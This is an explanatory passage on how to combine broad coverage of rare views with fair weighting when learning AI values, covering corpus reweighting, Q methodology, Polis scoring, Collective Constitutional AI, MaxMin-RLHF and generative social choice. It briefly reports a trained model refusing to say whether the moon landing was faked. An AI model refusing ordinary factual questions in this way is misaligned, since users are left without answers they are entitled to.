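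The number of people who hold a view is better evidence for it when they have examined the reasons. Steel and colleagues discuss news reports that give climate scientists and climate sceptics equal attention. There is a good case for reporting views in proportion here, because the scientists' near-agreement reflects evidence. But the right proportions depend on the choice of population, since the public is far more divided than climate scientists are. If 490 members of a panel of 500 have never heard the argument for C, the fact that they don't hold C is hardly evidence against it. Their answers would be more informative if an organiser explained the argument and asked them again.

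### Who may leave a view out?

Hearing every viewpoint would mean hearing some that are cruel and many that are merely foolish. Mansbridge says that an assembly should not simply reproduce every view in the country, and that the selection of representatives should to some degree work against views that are useless or harmful to the country as a whole. This requires someone to decide which views are useless or harmful.

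People who make that choice may mistake an unfamiliar view for a harmful one. Majorities have often considered a minority's way of life harmful, and later majorities have disagreed. Crude rules increase this risk. When C4's makers tried to exclude pornography, they also excluded gay men's ordinary conversation. Choosing a panel doesn't avoid the problem, because its members may hold cruel views too, and proportional weight would give the most popular of those views the most influence.

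A developer who deletes a cruel view from her only corpus can't later discover that she misjudged it, and a model trained on what remains may be less able to recognise or answer it. People can still challenge her decision if she keeps the view and its reasons but doesn't let the view guide how the model acts. Dryzek and Niemeyer expect good discussion to weaken poorly supported positions, which is another reason to hear a position before rejecting it. This does not justify keeping everything. Working instructions for a weapon add danger without adding a moral consideration, and threats can drive people out of a discussion. A view's supporters can usually state their reasons without either.

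Breadth also takes time and attention. A group that tried to hear every position on euthanasia might never finish, because people can keep inventing new ones. Mansbridge's test of relevance helps limit this by requiring each new speaker to add information or insight that bears on the decision. But she acknowledges that people will often disagree about which perspectives add to understanding, so someone has to judge relevance, just as someone has to judge harm.

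### Minorities that always lose

Proportional votes do not guarantee proportional influence over decisions. If 10% of a population disagrees with the other 90% on every question and the majority wins every vote, the 10% lose every time. According to *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design* (Hobbs, 2017), this problem of designing institutions so that minority groups can have their interests heard arises across the globe.

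How many people always lose depends on how often the same people are outnumbered. If ten questions each divide a population 60 to 40 and the same 40% lose every vote, two people in five get nothing they want. If people's positions on one question are unrelated to their positions on the others, only about one person in 10,000 loses all ten. This is why Mansbridge says proportional representation cannot create legitimacy alone. She thinks it comes close enough if a country has strong protections for minority rights and either some form of power sharing or cross-cutting interests, which mean that people who lose one vote often win another.

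Kymlicka describes a case where a proportionate number of seats would not have been enough. When he wrote, Aboriginal people made up 3.5% of Canada's population and 1% of its federal MPs. Proportional representation would have more than tripled their seats, but other MPs could still have outvoted them on everything. Many people in Canada's smaller provinces wanted a Senate with equal numbers from every province because they feared that the two largest provinces would always prevail. Kymlicka argues that the same reasoning applies to social groups whose interests a majority may neglect.

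A veto would protect a permanent minority more firmly, but Mansbridge observes that vetoes favour existing arrangements, including unjust ones, and lead to disputes over which groups deserve them. Dryzek and Niemeyer see no justification for giving the representative of a discourse a veto over decisions that affect it. If the holders of every rare viewpoint had a veto, a developer could hardly adopt any rule.

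An AI model that always gave everyone the majority's answer would create a permanent minority. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering gave the smaller group's answer on roughly its share of the questions used in training, which is better for that group than losing every time. But a religious minority might prefer to lose nine disputes about taxes and win one about burial, and these models did not let the smaller group win on the questions it cared about most.

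### What this means for learning values

A source of values can be good for finding considerations but poor for settling disputes, or the reverse. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to help families after a relative has suffered a catastrophic brain injury. Most people accept that a person is dead once her whole brain has permanently stopped working, but some religious people believe that she is alive while her heart beats. A system that had never encountered this belief might speak of "the body" to a family that believes their relative is still alive.

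To avoid this mistake, the system needs a clear account of the belief and the reasons for it, perhaps with examples of how its holders disagree. It doesn't need data on whether one person in 50 or one in 5,000 shares the belief. It also doesn't have to settle a dispute at this stage, since it can ask the family what they believe and choose its words accordingly. A web corpus is more likely than a small panel to contain such an account.

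A dispute arises if the family wants the hospital to continue ventilation and another patient needs the bed. Explanation might soften the disagreement, but only one patient can have the bed. The hospital needs a rule that people on both sides have reason to accept, so it matters how many people support each option and whether each of them has had an equal say. The number of web pages on each side is a poor guide to either. A well-chosen panel is much better, although a majority could still adopt a rule that always goes against the same small religion. Counting everyone equally also ignores that the family has far more at stake than most of the people voting.

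Developers can easily confuse the two tasks because ordinary training methods combine them. When a model learns to predict text, the frequency of a view affects how likely the model is to express it, so the corpus helps settle disputes even if the developer wanted only its range of ideas. Panel members who vote on a fixed list of answers settle disputes using only the considerations on the list or those they already knew.

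Developers also cannot always tell which task they face. People who believe that the patient is alive may regard the hospital's rule as a factual mistake, while the hospital's managers see a conflict over scarce beds. If only the managers classify the question, they may go straight to a vote without hearing why the family thinks the vote is about killing someone.

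## How can broad coverage and fair weighting be combined?

A developer can combine breadth and proportion by gathering views by one rule and weighting them by another. For example, she could collect every argument about euthanasia that she can find, then let a randomly selected panel decide between them. Researchers have proposed several designs that separate the two tasks, but each has a step at which view C can drop out.

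### Reweighting a corpus

The simplest approach is to keep the corpus and change how much each document counts. Survey researchers do this with polls by dividing a group's share of the population by its share of the sample and giving each member that weight. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 authors in a small corpus are under 45, but only half of all adults are. Each younger author gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older author 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each age group has half the total weight. A developer can apply the weights by multiplying each document's loss during training, or by training on some documents more often than others.

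Weighting reduces precision, because half the estimate now depends on 200 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this with a formula for the effective sample size, where *w* is each person's weight:

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,562.5 = 640. If opinions have the same variance σ² in every group, a weighted average has a variance of σ² × Σ *w*²/(Σ *w*)², and the average of a simple random sample of *m* people has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. The effective sample size falls quickly as the weights become more unequal. With only ten older authors, each would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

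Weighting by age can also leave most of a bias in place. Suppose younger and older people each make up half the population, but younger people write 80% of the corpus. Among younger people, 60% support a law, whether or not they write online. Only 30% of older people support it, but 50% of the older people who write online do. True support is then 45%. The unweighted corpus gives 58%, and weighting by age reduces this only to 55%, because writing online is still correlated with support among older people (a data defect correlation).

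Developers rarely know authors' ages or other traits. If they have usernames, they can make a more modest correction by dividing the weight of each post by the number of posts its author wrote. In the earlier example of a forum with a few heavy posters, this would raise the effective sample size from 155 to 1,000, but people who never post would still not be represented.

A developer could instead weight documents by viewpoint, counting each document four times if it states C. She would first need a survey to estimate what share of people hold C, and software that recognises C reliably. If the software found all 5,000 documents that state C but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other 10 million or so, about two thirds of the documents she counted four times would not state C. If no document in the corpus states C, weighting cannot add it.

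### Choosing speakers by viewpoint

Dryzek and Niemeyer, who want assemblies to represent discourses, suggest finding the main discourses on an issue before choosing anyone to speak for them. One method they describe is Q methodology, in which researchers collect several hundred statements on the issue from discussion groups, newspaper letters, talk radio, speeches or blogs. They then choose 35 to 60 of different kinds, such as claims about who can act or what motivates people. Each participant ranks these from "most agree" to "most disagree".

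Q methodology identifies people who rank the statements in similar ways, whereas an ordinary survey analysis might identify questions that people tend to answer in the same way. Factor analysis reduces the rankings to a few typical ones, and researchers interpret each as a discourse. A participant's loading on a discourse is the correlation between her ranking and that discourse's typical ranking. The organiser can invite the people with the highest loadings on each discourse to speak for it.

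Dryzek and Niemeyer cite a study of Russia in the late 1990s that found three political discourses: commitment to democracy despite the country's troubles, regret at the end of the Soviet Union, and support for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a public relations manager had the highest loading on the first (70) and a teacher on the second (59). A student and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics tied for the highest on the third (60). An organiser who picked people by occupation would have had little reason to expect the student and the construction worker to share a viewpoint.

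The method can cover the main discourses with 15 to 20 speakers, far fewer than a random panel would need. But a discourse usually appears in the analysis only if several participants share it. If researchers tested 300 random people, there would be a 55% chance that nobody held C and only a 12% chance that two or more did. C's argument might still be included among the 60 statements if it were taken from a blog post. Participants could then react to it, though nobody would be there to defend it.

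Giving each discourse the same number of speakers does not reflect how many people hold it. If the organiser tested a random sample, she could weight a final vote by the share of people whose highest loading was on each discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest another way to separate the tasks. People who identify strongly with one discourse may be better at raising new ideas, while people with ties to several may be better at reaching a verdict. They call this speculative but easy to test. They also acknowledge the danger of giving power to "an unaccountable social scientific elite", since researchers choose the statements and interpret the factors.

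### Open statements followed by votes

In Polis, an open-source program for online consultation, the organiser writes a few initial statements and participants can add their own. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. The software fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, and divides participants into two to five opinion groups.

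Polis then scores each statement by its support across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score, which other researchers call group-aware consensus. For each group, the software calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results together. The added numbers put a group with no votes at one half, and keep a handful of early votes from producing an extreme estimate.

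Consider two opinion groups, one of 900 people and one of 100, in which everyone votes on two statements.

| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the group of 900 | 95% | 70% |
| Support in the group of 100 | 20% | 70% |
| Overall support | 87.5% | 70% |
| Polis score | 0.195 | 0.487 |

The first statement would easily win a simple vote, but its score is less than half the second's. A small group can therefore block a statement that nearly everyone else wants. If all 100 members of the small group opposed a statement, its score could not exceed 1/102, or about 0.01.

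Only people whom the software places in a separate group have this power. If two of the 900 hold C and vote against a statement that the other 898 support, their votes lower its score by only about 0.2%. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the software may assign people to a group whose centre is far from their views, and that its mapping technique was not designed for yes-or-no votes.

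The groups Polis produces can be unstable. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined publicly exported data from 119 Polis conversations. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched Polis's in only 70. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. Still, an organiser who publishes the groups as a finding about the public may partly be reporting the order in which people voted.

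Polis can also hide an unpopular statement before most people see it. The rule it used from 2018 to early 2025, and again from July 2026, shows statements with more agreement more often. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone supported has 121 times the priority of one everyone opposed, if both statements divide the groups equally well. If the first ten people to see C's argument reject it, few others are likely to see it. Polis's 140-character limit also leaves little room for C's reasons.

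*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can favour uneven support. Suppose 60 people out of 100 approve a statement, and the opinion groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving out the added numbers. If instead 30 people in each group approve, the score rises to 3/7 × 1, or about 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not approve. Remesh, another consultation platform, avoids this by using the lowest approval rate in any group.

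Blair and colleagues also tested the Polis score on surveys in which French voters could approve several presidential candidates. In 2007 it ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12, although 47% of voters approved of him and his support was broad. Two alternative measures ranked him first. Instead of relying on a single grouping, they average results over every split between people who approve and disapprove of some other candidate. When the researchers hid most of the votes and imitated Polis's way of choosing statements, the Polis ranking became negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data, while the alternatives stayed fairly stable. The typical conversation in a library of real Polis datasets had only 15.5% of possible votes, which is low enough to cause concern. However, a voter in the French test would have rated only about two candidates at that level, while a Polis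 participant may have voted on dozens of statements.

A statement might also win support from several groups because it is vague enough for each to read it differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between ambiguity and support across opposing groups in four Polis datasets. Vagueness is therefore probably not the main reason that statements win such support.

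### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a language model. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its choices as training data.

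A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, but could not match them on race. The organisers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the population. People who avoid technology may have distinctive views about how it should behave.

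The organisers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

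Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues report their sizes as 708 and 386, a total of 1,094, which exceeds the stated number of participants. The average statement scored 0.64, the score a statement would get with 80% support in both groups. The researchers take the high agreement as a sign that public input might bridge partisan divides. But agreement is common on Polis. Gelauff found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so part of the apparent consensus may come from the format.

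To write the constitution, the organisers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements by hand and turned each one into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The cut-off score was 0.723, so with two groups, a statement needed at least 72% support in each.

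*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The requirement is stricter than a simple majority, because more than 28% of either group could keep a statement out, but it does little to help a small minority add one. The first stage was open to rare views, since any participant could propose C, but C could enter the constitution only if most people in both groups came to agree with it.

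About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. In a safety comparison, the models differed by a barely significant 22 Elo points, which means one would win about 53% of the time. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. The clearest difference was in social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias in all nine categories tested, including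 disability.

The public model matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model, for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it followed the principles on impartiality and so refused more often to give political opinions. The public had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares the public's views. On factual questions, the public model could be more direct. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

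The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow particular principles. Participants also never voted on how the model should choose when principles conflict, for example when one favours free speech and another favours protecting vulnerable people.

### Training for the worst-off group

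A developer could change how training combines people's preferences instead of choosing different principles. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that a single reward model averages everyone's preferences, weighting each group by the number of judgements it provides. They prove a minimum for how far the finished model falls short of what a group would choose for itself. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

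In one experiment with film reviews, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. Ordinary training with one reward model produced very positive reviews but did not satisfy the minority's preference for short ones.

Their alternative first sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model to each. It begins with a guess about which raters belong together, fits the reward models, reassigns raters to the model that best predicts their choices, and repeats. The language model then learns to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off:

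min over *u* of Σ π(*y*) *r*ᵤ(*y*) − β × KL

Here *r*ᵤ(*y*) is the score that group *u*'s reward model gives to answer *y*, and the other terms are the same as in ordinary RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing methods on two language models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

To see how the rule differs from proportional weight, suppose 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, and a developer can train a model in one of three ways.

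| Model | Satisfaction of the 90% | Satisfaction of the 10% | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C-free compromise | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Proportional weighting selects model A, and the worst-off rule selects model B, which seems a reasonable compromise. But if B were unavailable, the worst-off rule would choose the last model, and nine people in ten would lose almost everything so that the rest could gain 0.1. It would make the same choice if the smaller group were 0.2% of the population. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-off rule is what a developer gets by always choosing the weights that make the weighted average as low as possible, so population shares do not affect the choice.

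The rule also requires a common scale for satisfaction. Comparisons between answers reveal only the differences between a group's scores, so adding 5 to all of that group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. A developer must therefore decide where each group's scale begins, because the preference data can't determine it. The rule won't help C's holders if there are too few of them for the sorting step to identify them as a group.

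### A statement for every large group

A model with one set of rules forces groups to share an outcome, but an organiser who only needs a short list of viewpoints can divide the places on it between groups. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) combines voting theory with language models to do this. Participants describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how strongly each participant would support any new statement, and is also used to write statements that a chosen set of participants would support.

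To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure looks for a statement that a group of 20 would strongly support. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. If 60 people share one view and 40 share another, the larger group can get three statements and the smaller group two. Taking the five most popular statements could give all five to the larger group.

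The method adapts a standard from voting theory called justified representation. With *n* people and *k* places, a group of at least *n*/*k* people who agree on a statement has a claim to representation. The guarantee is weak, because only one member of each such group has to get something they like at least as much as the statement the group agrees on. It covers any statement someone could write, including ones no participant thought of, provided the language model predicts support accurately and finds the best statements.

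*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the earlier researchers used the method to produce five statements representing Americans' views on chatbot personalisation. A list of five statements guarantees representation only for groups of at least 20%. C's holders would need a list of 500 to get the same guarantee. The predictions are also likely to be worst for people with unusual opinions, since simulated participants in *PRISM-X* were far more alike than the real ones.

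Some evidence suggests that people notice the difference between selection rules. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample saw different summaries of a consultation. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis. Still, a list of five statements that contradict one another doesn't specify which one a model should act on.

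### Web text first, then a panel

Another design would use web text to find considerations and a panel to judge them. For the hospital that must decide how long to ventilate patients whose brains have stopped working, a researcher would search unfiltered web text, including pages in languages with few speakers, for every distinct position on when death occurs. She would collect the reasons people give for each position and ask people who hold it to correct its description. A random panel, with extra members from the religions most affected, would then read the positions, question some of the people who hold them, and vote on the hospital's rule.

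Researchers have tried parts of this. In Q methodology, they take statements from blogs and letters and ask people to rank them. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants judged answers written by a language model, so the survey used web text indirectly. Neither method starts by searching for the rarest views.

Choosing which considerations from the web search go to the panel has the most influence on the result, because the panel can't judge them all. Suppose the search finds 2,000 distinct considerations, and each of 500 panel members has time to judge 40. Each consideration would get ten votes, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. If someone cut the list to 100, each would get 200 votes and the margin would fall to about 7 points, but the panel would never see the other 1,900.

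How the researcher shortens the list matters as much as its final length. If she picked 100 of the documents on the question at random, she would have only a 5% chance of including C. If she picked one statement for each distinct viewpoint, she would be much more likely to include C, but she would have to decide which viewpoints were distinct. A language model could sort the statements faster, though models' summaries tend to represent unusual opinions less well than others.

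Whoever makes the list can therefore exclude a view without anyone voting against it. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers who would train the model also removed three quarters of the statements, though they published their data. Gelauff found that in 59 of 115 conversations, organisers had to approve each statement before anyone else could see it. Polis doesn't tell participants whether their statements were accepted. An AI company that made the list could leave out arguments against its own business, perhaps because it sincerely considered them irrelevant.

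The organiser could give the task to people outside the company, or let a second panel review the exclusions. She could also let panel members put a statement back on the list. She would then have to publish everything the search found, with a reason for each exclusion, because panel members can't restore a statement they don't know was removed.
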